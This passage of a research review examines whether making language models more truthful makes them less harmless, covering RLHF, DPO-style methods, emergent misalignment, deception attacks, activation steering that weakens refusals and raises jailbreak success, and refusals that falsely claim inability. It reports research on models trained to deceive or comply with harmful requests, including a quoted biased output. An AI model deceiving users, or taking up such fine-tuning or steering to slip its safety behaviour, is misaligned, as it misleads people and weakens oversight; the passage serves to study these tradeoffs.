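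The same thing could have happened to the small models in Li and colleagues' experiment. Most of the answers in Anthropic's data came from models with 52 billion parameters, which had probably learned many facts that a model with 1.4 billion had not. If so, the loss of truthfulness came from imitating a model that had learned more, and had little to do with harmlessness.

### Larger models improved on both

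Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) got the opposite result on truthfulness with much of the same data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning improved the large models' scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with size. Training for both helpfulness and harmlessness also made models much less harmful than training for helpfulness alone, so truthfulness and harmlessness rose together.

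It probably helped that Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest answer. But raters rarely checked facts and often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Li and colleagues used labels from the same project, so the instructions cannot explain why their models became less truthful.

Two other differences might explain why the experiments had different results. One is model size. The largest models in the later experiment had about 7 billion parameters. In the earlier one, small models got worse at a wide range of language tasks after RLHF, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better or stayed level. Bai and colleagues warned that studies of small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, but they based this only on other research,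 which had found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy.

The other difference is that Bai and colleagues did not use SFT to train their models to imitate the chosen answers. They started from models trained to behave as if they had a helpful, honest and harmless prompt, then went straight to reinforcement learning. In the later experiment, SFT caused most of the drop in truthfulness. Training a large model with SFT and a small one without it would show which difference matters more.

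The preference model that supplied the reward chose the correct answer on 86% of the items in Askell and colleagues' HHH test, compared with a human average of 75%, but its three most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst one, it scored a polished but false explanation of US presidential elections above an answer that admitted ignorance. The explanation said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes, but the real figures are 538 and 270.

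On a test of about 200 items, three mistakes lower the score by only 1.5 points, so an overall accuracy of 86% doesn't show that they have a common cause. Training against such a reward could favour a confident bluff over an honest "I don't know". Bai and colleagues note that the example may be unusual, because people wrote the bad answer and the preference model had trained only on answers from models. They did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

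### Whether size helps every property

A newer experiment suggests that scale affects different properties differently. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much training compute it takes to bring a fault below a fixed level in models of different sizes. If $N$ is the size of the model, the compute needed for fault $r$ is

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

An exponent $\alpha_r$ below 1 means the cost of the correction grows more slowly than model size. The main results come from Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

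| Fault | Exponent | Compute needed for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky dispositions that the model states | 0.48 | 3.0 times as much |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 7.8 times as much |

By this measure, correcting false answers takes about the same effort at any model size, while the effort to correct sycophancy may grow almost in proportion to size. The sycophancy estimate is too uncertain to show whether the exponent is above or below 1. The truthfulness result also weakens a lot if the target depends on how many errors the model made to begin with. Canale measured each property separately, so the experiment does not show whether correcting one fault makes another worse. But it gives reason to doubt that truthfulness and sycophancy, which many people would consider parts of honesty, follow the same trend with size.

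Comparisons of finished models give conflicting results on whether larger models are more honest. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute were less honest. In *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, open models with more than 30 billion parameters averaged 0.47 on MASK, while smaller ones averaged 0.40. Among closed models, full versions averaged 0.57 and the lighter "Flash" versions 0.38. These groups differ in training as well as size, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

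### Comparing training methods

Li and colleagues found similar results for PPO and DPO, but the choice of method can matter. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (offering a safe alternative when refusing). They took a Llama-7B model that had already been through SFT and trained it further on a mixture of general and safety data.

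Besides PPO and DPO, they tested KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of answers, and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in one stage. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The factuality and conciseness scores below are the share of answers at least as good as the reference. The safety score combines harmlessness with correct decisions about when to refuse. All three scores are for answers to prompts unlike the training data.

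| Method | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.605 | 0.602 | 0.487 |
| PPO | 0.589 | 0.862 | 0.561 |
| ORPO | 0.621 | 0.712 | 0.441 |
| DPO | 0.662 | 0.917 | 0.256 |
| KTO | 0.669 | 0.803 | 0.319 |

Every method improved safety by a large margin, and all except PPO improved factuality. After DPO, the model answered 11.0% of harmful requests, down from 58.1%, while its refusals of safe requests rose only from 1.4% to 2.2%.

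PPO is the only method in the table that shows a tradeoff combined scores could hide, but the evidence is weak. Its factuality is 1.6 points lower than with SFT only, while the sampling error on 805 prompts is about 3.4 points either way. Janiak and colleagues also report inconsistent results for PPO. When answers were sampled less randomly, one of their tables gives its factuality as 0.589 and another implies 0.657. The SFT model scored 0.620, so whether PPO lowered or raised factuality depends on which table is right.

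DPO and KTO may have raised factuality scores by teaching the model to say more, without making it more accurate. The judge's definition of factuality includes completeness, which longer answers can satisfy more easily. The ranking by factuality is the reverse of the ranking by conciseness, except for the positions of DPO and KTO. The judge also agreed with people less often on factuality (77.6%) than on whether the model answered harmful requests (98.4%).

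These results conflict with Li and colleagues' less than they appear to. Janiak and colleagues compared each method with a model that had already been through SFT, so their comparison left out any truthfulness lost at that stage. An evaluator who tests only the last stage of training could report a gain in truthfulness even if training as a whole had reduced it.

### Training for honesty alone

Yang and colleagues tested whether honesty and harmlessness conflict directly by checking whether making Llama-2-Chat-13B more honest also made it less harmless. They asked the model each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times to estimate whether it knew the answer, then trained it on those questions in two ways. The first method trained the model to state how sure it was, from "absolutely certain" to "really not sure", and to decline questions it almost never got right. The second trained it on all ten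 of its answers to each question, with "I don't know" in place of the wrong ones.

| | Before training | Stating confidence | Training on ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 50.00 | 74.12 | 75.91 |
| Trivia accuracy | 73.71% | 73.34% | 68.88% |
| Helpfulness, rated 1–10 by GPT-4 | 8.62 | 8.61 | 8.56 |
| Safe answers to 700 risky prompts | 666 | 662 | 669 |

Harmlessness hardly changed. Differences of three or four safe answers out of 700 are well within the noise, and the judge rated all the remaining answers controversial rather than unsafe. The model's developers had already trained it for safety, so harmlessness had little room to improve, but it could have fallen substantially and didn't.

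Helpfulness on 1,320 general requests barely changed either, but the average may hide a loss on programming tasks. GPT-4's rating for those tasks fell from 6.11 to about 5.70 with both methods. Programming made up only 9% of the requests, so a drop of 0.4 lowers the overall rating by less than 0.04. A second LLM judge's ratings for the same tasks stayed almost the same, so the drop is doubtful.

The loss of usefulness was much clearer on an exam-style test with multiple-choice questions. The model rarely gave "I don't know" answers there, so Yang and colleagues added 284 such questions to the training data. With the ten-answer method, the honesty score rose from 50.01 before any honesty training to 67.17, but accuracy fell from 47.17% to 33.73%. The model now declined 44.61% of the questions it could have answered. Honesty training can therefore make a model less useful even when it doesn't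 affect harmlessness.

*TruthRL* (2025) rewards truthfulness during reinforcement learning, with different rewards for correct answers, admissions of uncertainty and false answers. It had the highest accuracy and the fewest false answers of the methods compared. But all four of its benchmarks test knowledge, so they don't measure harmlessness.

Rewarding correct answers may slightly reduce safety. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a final training stage for open models that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. During this stage, the average score on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 89.0 to 88.3 for the one with 70 billion. Maths scores improved for the smaller model. The drops in safety are small, and solving maths problems is not the same as being honest, but the results are a reason to repeat safety tests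 after training unrelated to safety.

### Training that makes both worse

Bad training data can damage honesty and harmlessness together. In one form of this, called emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, when they found that models trained this way gave unethical answers.

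Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, asked whether the damage extends to honesty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on code, maths and medical advice, using either correct or flawed examples. On the MASK questions that test factual answers under pressure, the honesty score was 56.9 after correct maths and 34.3 after flawed maths. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. None of the training examples put the model under pressure to lie.

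The effect varied with the training data. Training on flawed maths did not lower honesty on MASK's disinformation questions. On a second test, which checks whether the final answer contradicts the model's own reasoning, the deception rate was 34.46% after training on badly flawed medical advice and 22.16% after training on correct advice. After training on badly insecure code, the rate was 26.79%, almost the same as the original model's 26.94%.

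When flawed medical advice made up only 1% of otherwise ordinary training data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's. With 5% bad data, the model scored 81.50 on a maths test, the same as with none, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed the loss of honesty.

Hu and colleagues measured dishonesty and relied on earlier work for evidence of harmful behaviour. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) linked dishonesty and harmful behaviour more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on misleading answers to trivia questions, then gave each model 150 provocative prompts on subjects such as religion and gender. An automated classifier scored the most toxic of ten responses to each prompt. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from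 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini, although the training data contained nothing toxic.

Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models generalised from false facts to bad norms. A simpler explanation is that the training also taught them to give very short answers. Asked why one ethnic group does better at school than another, the fine-tuned GPT-4o replied, "They are naturally smarter." A longer answer would have had room for context and caveats. The study compared the fine-tuned models with models that had no fine-tuning, so it cannot separate the effect of false answers from that of short ones. Fine-tuning a third set of models on short, correct answers would separate the two.

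Dishonesty does not always spread from one topic to others. When the same researchers trained GPT-4o to mislead on a single topic, it gave false answers to 64.72% of questions on that topic but only 2.98% on others. If a test covered five topics equally, including this one, the overall rate would be about 15%. A model that is unusable on one topic would then look mildly unreliable on all of them.

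### What determines the direction

These experiments conflict less if the relationship between honesty and harmlessness depends on the training data. Let $Q_k$ be a model's score on property $k$, and let $u$ be the change that training makes to its parameters. For a small change,

$$\Delta Q_k \approx \nabla Q_k \cdot u$$

The gradient $\nabla Q_k$ is the direction in which the score $Q_k$ rises fastest. Honesty and harmlessness both rise if $u$ points partly along both gradients, but one rises and the other falls if $u$ points partly along one gradient and partly against the other. A different dataset gives a different $u$, so the two properties can move together in one training run and in opposite directions in another, even in the same model.

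Li and colleagues used a related idea to trace changes to individual training examples. An influence function estimates how giving more weight to training example $z_i$ would change the model's loss on test example $z'_j$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z'_j) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z'_j)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $H$ describes how the loss curves around their current values. Calculating this separately for truthfulness and harmlessness could identify examples that help one and hurt the other. For truthfulness in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a small number of SFT examples accounted for most of the estimated effect. If the estimate is right, removing those examples might prevent much of the drop in truthfulness, but Li and colleagues did not test this by retraining the models without them.

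*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports an experiment that did retrain a model on filtered data. Removing the examples that its method linked to a loss of safety reduced the success rate of one type of attack on Qwen3-1.7B from 47.67% to 37.00%, and the model kept its general ability. Removing examples at random did not help. The benchmarks in the results table measure attacks, over-refusal and capability but not honesty, so they would not show whether the filter had also removed honest answers.

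Honesty and harmlessness moved together most clearly when the training data carried a broad signal. Bai and colleagues' raters rewarded both in the same project, and the large models improved on both. Training on flawed advice and false trivia seems to have taught models something more general than the errors themselves, and both properties got worse. Narrow honesty training changed how a model handled trivia but did not change its harmlessness. The two properties are most likely to move apart when the data rewards a habit, such as agreeing with the user, that helps on one test and hurts on another. This is a plausible explanation of Li and colleagues' results, but their moral-judgement test is too weak to establish it.

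## Steering experiments: raising truthfulness inside the model

A training dataset changes many habits at once, so it is hard to tell which change made a model less safe. Steering is a narrower intervention. It shifts a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, while the model is answering. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, $d$ is a direction linked to a behaviour and $s$ is the strength, the simplest kind of steering replaces $h$ with

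$$h' = h + s\,d$$

Researchers can then vary $s$ and measure truthfulness and harmlessness at each setting.

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) began by applying two published methods for making models more truthful to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. Inference-time intervention (ITI) acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between words, and boosts those most closely linked to true answers. TruthX uses a second network to learn a "truthful" direction, then pushes the model's activations along it. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA score, but they also raised its attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongREJECT, sets of about 500 and 300 harmful requests. They used an automated classifier to identify unsafe answers.

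The sample answers show that these scores are only loosely related to truth and harm. After TruthX steering, the model gave advice on writing an article that makes a false claim about a vaccine, so a model can answer questions more truthfully and still help someone else deceive. One of the "successful attacks" after ITI steering is a guide to lighting a campfire, with safety tips, so some of the increase in attack success may involve little harm.

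### One direction at different strengths

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the model's activations that controls hallucination, the tendency to make false statements. They fine-tuned the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The add-on had rank 1, so it could push activations along only one line. Pushing one way made the model hallucinate more, and the other way made it more truthful.

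The table shows the results of steering the model increasingly strongly towards truthfulness. The last column is the equal-weight average of the TruthfulQA score and 100 minus the AdvBench attack success rate.

| Strength | TruthfulQA | AdvBench attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 56.7 |
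| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 | 46.2 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 25.7 |

At strength 2, truthfulness is 1.2 points higher than without steering, but attack success is also 1.4 points higher, so the average barely moves and the small tradeoff is hidden. At strength 5, the model complies with three-quarters of the AdvBench requests and the average falls by more than half, but readers can't tell from the average alone that truthfulness rose while safety fell sharply.

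The tradeoff hidden by the average may not be real. Even with all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the sampling error would be about 2.4 points either way, so the 1.2-point gain could easily be noise. The loss of safety is more credible, because harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from about one to eight or nine. None of these settings is a clear case of masking, because the tradeoff that clearly exceeds the noise also shows up in the average.

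This depends on how the scores are scaled, though. TruthfulQA scores span 12.3 points and AdvBench scores span 74, so rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 makes each point of truthfulness count six times as much as a point of safety. The model steered at strength 3 then ranks first with 0.58, ahead of the unsteered model's 0.52, although it complies with more than a quarter of the harmful requests. On the original scales, the average at strength 5 would match the unsteered model's only if truthfulness had about 86% of the weight.

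Testing a single steering strength is also risky. Attack success rises by 1.4 points between no steering and strength 2, then by 25.7 points between strengths 2 and 3. A developer who tested only strength 2 could therefore greatly underestimate the increase at strength 3.

### Whether the model became more truthful

A score of 14.4 is unusually low for TruthfulQA. The best model of 2021 was both truthful and informative on 21% of the questions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct is much newer. The scoring method is a likely reason. When Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated a repair for the tradeoff, they also used a multiple-choice version of the test, on which the score rose from 34.8 to 36.5. Even at strength 5, the steered model scores only 26.1 on the original scale, so the experiment shows a slight improvement in a model that still does badly on truthfulness.

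If the scoring counted evasive answers as wrong, steering could have raised the score by making the model more willing to answer but not more accurate. That would also explain the loss of refusals. One of the paper's examples supports this explanation. The original model declines a question about race and crime, while the "truthful response" lists crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which strongly suggests that the model made them up.

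Strong steering may also damage the model more generally. Some of its answers to harmful requests open with garbled words such as "I'm't". The dose table has no measure of fluency or general ability, so readers cannot tell whether truthfulness conflicts with refusal specifically or the steering caused broader damage. Steering in a random direction at the same strengths would help distinguish the two. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried one step in the opposite direction, towards hallucination. Truthfulness fell to 10.7 and attack success to 0.2%, which fits their explanation, but the change in attack success is only about three answers.

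The tests of ITI on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters don't include results for the same models without steering, so we can't tell how much ITI changed them. The evidence for the tradeoff therefore comes mostly from one small model.

### Attention heads that do two jobs

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that some attention heads carry signals for both refusal and hallucination. They suspect that aggressive safety training taught the model to suppress information, using the same heads for dangerous details and ordinary facts. Damping those heads to recover the facts would then weaken refusal as well.

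To find the heads, they switched them off one at a time. For a question with a correct answer $y^{+}$ and a false answer $y^{-}$, let $P$ be the probability that the intact model gives an answer and $P_{\setminus a}$ the probability with head $a$ switched off. The head's influence is

$$C_a = \log\frac{P(y^{-})}{P_{\setminus a}(y^{-})} - \log\frac{P(y^{+})}{P_{\setminus a}(y^{+})}$$

A positive value means that the head favours the false answer. Applying the same method to harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer, identifies the heads that favour refusal. The two groups overlapped noticeably, and steering towards truthfulness weakened both.

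Next, in the original model, they removed the contribution of the 20 heads that ranked highest in the overlap and boosted heads that do not support refusal. Attack success rose sharply. This supports the idea that the 20 heads help the model refuse, although boosting the other heads may have caused some of the increase. The reported result covers only attack success, so it does not establish that the same heads cause hallucination. If the explanation is right, removing the shared heads should also raise the TruthfulQA score, while removing heads that support only refusal should not change it.

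The overlap may partly reflect the test format. In both searches, the model had to choose between options A and B, so a head that helps pick a letter might appear in both groups whatever the subject.

A 2024 study by Xiao, Wan and colleagues, *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, found much less overlap. They searched Llama-2-13B-Chat for the heads behind three behaviours: correcting a false premise in a question, staying neutral on matters of preference and answering safe requests that sound dangerous. Correcting false premises shared only two heads, or 4%, with the other two behaviours. Those two, which both involve deciding whether to decline, shared seven. The later study used a different model, tests and search method, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but the smaller overlap in the 2024 study is a reason to doubt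 that shared heads are a general feature of language models.

### Separating refusal from hallucination

If the signals for refusal and hallucination merely share space in the same heads, it should be possible to change one and protect the other. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this during fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. From the features in the shared heads, they discarded those linked to hallucination and kept those specific to refusal, which together define a subspace $S$. At each training step they removed the part of the update that lay in that subspace:

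$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g)$$

Here $g$ is the ordinary update and $\Pi_S(g)$ is its projection onto $S$. The model can still learn, but the updates should not change its refusal behavior.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on commonsense questions, once with only harmless data and once with 10% harmful examples mixed in. LoRA fine-tuning without the protection is the fairest comparison, because the repair uses LoRA too.

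| Training | Average accuracy on seven tasks | AdvBench attack success | StrongREJECT attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.15% | 0.77% | 0.32% |
| Harmless data, LoRA | 76.37% | 2.88% | 0.96% |
| Harmless data, LoRA with repair | 75.09% | 0.58% | 0.00% |
| Data with harmful examples, LoRA | 75.41% | 55.19% | 57.51% |
| Data with harmful examples, LoRA with repair | 73.59% | 4.04% | 1.92% |

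With harmless data there was little damage to repair. The repair helped much more with harmful examples, preventing most of the loss of safety while lowering accuracy by less than two points. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left attack success on AdvBench at 40%, so the choice of features matters. The repair also worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it cut AdvBench attack success after training on the mixed data from 14.04% to 0.00%. On that model, though, an existing method called SAP did about as well.

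The paper's main comparison overstates the gain in accuracy. The paper reports a rise of about 19 points over ordinary fine-tuning, from 56.15% to 75.09%, but the seven scores for ordinary fine-tuning average 68.7%, so the gain is about six points.

A bigger problem is that commonsense accuracy does not measure truthfulness. The gain of 1.7 points on multiple-choice TruthfulQA is within sampling error, and nobody applied the repair to the steering direction that caused the original tradeoff. A direct test would remove the refusal component from that direction and repeat the experiment at the same six strengths. If truthfulness still reached 26.1 while attack success stayed near 1%, the tradeoff would come from the steering method, not from a conflict between truthfulness and safety. The fine-tuning results make this outcome plausible.

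*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global (2026)* offers some indirect support. It traces most of the general ability that models lose during safety training to a small group of attention heads. When training skipped those heads, the models lost much less ability and were no less safe. General ability is not truthfulness either, but this is another case in which a more selective method avoided much of a tradeoff.

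### Steering several behaviours at once

Xiao and colleagues found that simple combinations of steering directions failed, a problem for a developer who wants a model to be both truthful and harmless. They steered Llama-2-13B-Chat with a separate direction for each of their three behaviours, then with the mean of the three. They compared the results with those of their own method, which adjusts only the heads linked to each behaviour. All scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

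| Behaviour | Unsteered | One direction alone | Mean of three directions | Selected heads, alone | Selected heads, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects false premises | 76.6 | 90.4 | 72.6 | 89.5 | 86.1 |
| Stays neutral | 10.8 | 39.2 | 5.0 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| Answers safe requests | 67.0 | 95.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 | 88.5 |

Averaging the directions eliminated all three gains. Scores fell slightly below those of the unsteered model, though drops of four to six points on tests of 120 to 209 questions could be noise. Some weakening is expected, since if three directions of equal length are at right angles, their mean pushes only a third as far along each. Losing the gains entirely suggests that the directions also interfered with one another.

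A combined score shows this kind of conflict clearly because all three behaviours get worse together. Their average falls from 51.5 without steering to 46.2 with the mean direction. Separate scores would still help a developer discover that each direction works by itself, which suggests that combining them causes the problem.

Adjusting selected heads kept most of the gains with little loss of safety. When all three behaviours were steered, the share of unsafe answers on AdvBench rose from 0.58% to 1.74%, while the correction of false premises improved by 9.6 points. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, steering at strength 3 raised truthfulness by 5.8 points and attack success by 27.1 points. The truthfulness tests differ, so these tradeoffs are only roughly comparable, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that the steering method matters a great deal.

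### Side effects in other models

Newer experiments make a fixed tradeoff look even less likely. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three small models and scored nine aspects of safety separately. Successful attempts to reduce hallucination usually had small side effects. In one exception, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it was given also made it more biased, worse at moral judgement, and willing to comply with some harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This happened even though the steering switched on only for prompts that seemed relevant.

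Siu and colleagues summarise side effects with a single number that avoids one weakness of an average. If $\Delta_i$ is the change on each of $n$ tests outside the target, their measure is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i^2}$$

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also makes them look the same, so a reader still needs the separate scores to know whether the model got safer. Like an average, the measure dilutes a large change on one test. If one of 16 tests moves by 40 points and the rest stay the same, $E$ is only 10.

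Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026) reported the opposite of the original tradeoff in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They added a hallucination direction while fine-tuning three models on data that encourages hallucination, then removed it before testing. The idea is that a model learns less of the habit if steering already supplies it during training. The table compares fine-tuning without steering to fine-tuning with the strongest steering.

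| Model | Attack success on HarmBench | Hallucination score after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering against hallucination made all three models much safer on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, but they still hallucinated a lot. The fine-tuning data probably explains much of the safety gain. Without steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data but only 8% after training on data that encourages sycophancy. The steering may have kept the data from weakening refusals, rather than making an already safe model safer. Each result also comes from a single training run.

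The same study shows how one harmlessness score can mislead, since a developer could report that safety was stable, better or worse depending on the test they chose. When Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B against sycophancy, HarmBench attack success was 48% both before and after. The StrongREJECT score improved, falling from 67% to 61%, but compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

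Some of the damage may come from steering in general and have little to do with truthfulness, since *Steering Externalities (2026)* found that steering a model merely to produce a certain output format made attacks more successful. Knowledge tests would not reveal the problem. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors (2026)*, steering made models easier to attack, but their scores on two knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5%. Ordinary refusal tests can also miss it. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff? (2026)* reports that steering against over-refusal largely preserved refusals of plainly worded harmful requests but made models more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Generally, the methods that increased usefulness the most also reduced resistance to attacks the most.

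### Whether steering predicts training

Training can raise truthfulness with much less loss of safety than steering. The honesty training by Yang and colleagues raised their honesty score by about 25 points and hardly changed the number of safe answers. Even in the study that found the steering tradeoff, LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data raised accuracy by nine points and AdvBench attack success by only two.

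One reason may be that simple steering pushes a model's activations in the same direction whether the user asks about history or weapons. Training can teach a model to behave differently in the two cases if the data includes both. Weak steering may still reveal that two behaviours are linked inside a model, but strong steering can push the activations far outside the range that training would produce.

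Fine-tuning can do more harm than steering. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat on the same small set of examples they had used for steering. The share of false premises it corrected fell from 76.6% to 67.0%, and its score on a privacy test fell from 100% to 36.4%, whereas steering had a negligible effect on privacy. With so few examples, fine-tuning may have disrupted the model's existing behavior without teaching it the new behavior.

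*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability (2026)* combines the two approaches by training a model to avoid activations that a probe (a small classifier) links to harmful or dishonest answers. On Mistral-7B, this gave a better balance of harmlessness and general ability than either DPO or steering. The method also raised Qwen3-14B's MASK honesty score while preserving its general ability. But the experiments targeted harmlessness and honesty in different models, so they don't show whether improving one reduces the other.

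In one of the harmlessness results, the trained model was asked how to make a bomb and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish. This answer would be a complete success on a harmlessness test, but it might not be on an honesty test if the model understood the question.

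## When a safe answer is a dishonest one

Dodging a dangerous request with a fajita recipe is unusual. Models usually refuse, often with "I cannot provide that". The refusal passes a harmlessness test, but "cannot" is false if the model has the information and would give it to someone who phrased the request differently.

A refusal that says "I can't" isn't necessarily a lie. A pharmacist who says "I can't sell you that without a prescription" is talking about the rules, and customers understand this. *SpecEval* (2025), which checks models against their developers' guidelines, quotes an OpenAI guideline that a refusal should consist of a brief apology and a "brief statement of inability to comply", such as "I can't help with that". That wording is at worst ambiguous, whereas "I have no information on that", the excuse in the fireworks example, is false if the model has the information.

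Refusal graders often don't distinguish between an assistant saying it cannot do a task and saying it will not. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) labels an answer a refusal if the assistant says that it cannot, will not or is not allowed to do the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) searches the start of each answer for phrases including "i'm not able", "it's impossible" and "it is not ethical", and treats them all alike. This is sensible for counting refusals, but it gives an assistant that falsely claims to be unable to do a task the same credit as one that openly declines.

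An honesty test that included dangerous requests could catch a model falsely claiming ignorance to avoid answering. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treat withholding information as deceptive if the evidence supports an attempt to create a false impression, but not if the model openly declines to disclose it. A false claim of ignorance would qualify, but the grader would need evidence that the model knew the answer, which the refusal itself doesn't provide.

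### Looking for dishonesty in harmless answers

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment*, looked for that evidence in the activations of three open chat models: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. Each model read factual statements after an instruction to pretend to be honest, then again after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The main direction in which the two sets of activations differed became the honesty direction $v_l$ for layer $l$. If $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at that layer for word $t$ of an answer, the word's honesty score is

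$$s_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{t,l} \cdot v_l$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and each $v_l$ has length one.

Huang and colleagues compared answers to ordinary requests with answers to Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a responsible model should decline. Honesty scores were significantly lower on Do-Not-Answer, especially near the start of each answer, where the refusal appears. The drop was smaller in Mistral-7B, whose developers had not used RLHF. Huang and colleagues conclude that RLHF encourages lying, because a false "I cannot" is an easy way to earn the reward for harmlessness.

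The direction may track something other than honesty, since the two sets of requests also differ in subject and tone. Isolated words such as "a" and "bombs" also scored as dishonest, which is hard to interpret as lying. And Mistral-7B differs from the Llama models in many ways besides RLHF. A better test would compare "I won't explain that" with "I don't know how to do that" as replies to the same request. If the score measures honesty, only the second reply should score low. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree about whether refusing is dishonest, since the meaning of "cannot" depends on context.

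### Raising honesty made the models more harmful

Next, they steered the models towards honesty in two ways. In the first, they added the fixed honesty direction to the activations. In the second, they calculated a new direction for each question from the difference between the activations under the honest and dishonest instructions. They then used a classifier to count harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer.

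| Model | Measure | No steering | Fixed direction | New direction per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | 5% | 22% | 11% |
| | TruthfulQA accuracy | 32% | 27% | 42% |
| Llama-2-13B | Harmful answers | 2% | 9% | 8% |
| | TruthfulQA accuracy | 35% | 36% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmful answers | 6% | 19% | 15% |
| | TruthfulQA accuracy | 50% | 45% | 54% |

The fixed direction made all three models more harmful but lowered the accuracy of two of them, so it is doubtful that greater honesty explains the extra harm. The steering may instead have weakened refusals, as strong steering towards truthfulness did in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

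The per-question direction gives a clearer case of masking. Steering raises the average of TruthfulQA accuracy and the share of harmless answers from 63.5 to 65.5 for Llama-2-7B and from 66.5 to 69.0 for Llama-2-13B. A developer who watched only that average would have seen both models hold steady or improve slightly, while harmful answers more than doubled in one and quadrupled in the other. For both models, the changes in accuracy and harm are too large to be sampling noise. Mistral's average fell from 72.0 to 69.5, so the same intervention would have looked bad there.

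None of this proves that the original refusals were lies. A model that openly said "I won't" might also give in after steering.

Huang and colleagues also compared which parameters mattered most for each property. The top 1% for harmlessness barely overlapped with the top 1% for honesty or helpfulness, while honesty and helpfulness shared many. They take the small overlap as a sign of conflict, but it could equally be an advantage, because if two properties depend on different parameters, training should be able to change one without affecting the other.

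### A training change meant to improve all three

The proposed remedy adds an honesty term to DPO. For each preferred answer in the training data, the model's activation $h_t$ at word $t$ moves towards a target $g_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - g_t \rVert^2\right], \qquad g_t = h_t + \alpha\,(h_t^{+} - h_t^{-})$$

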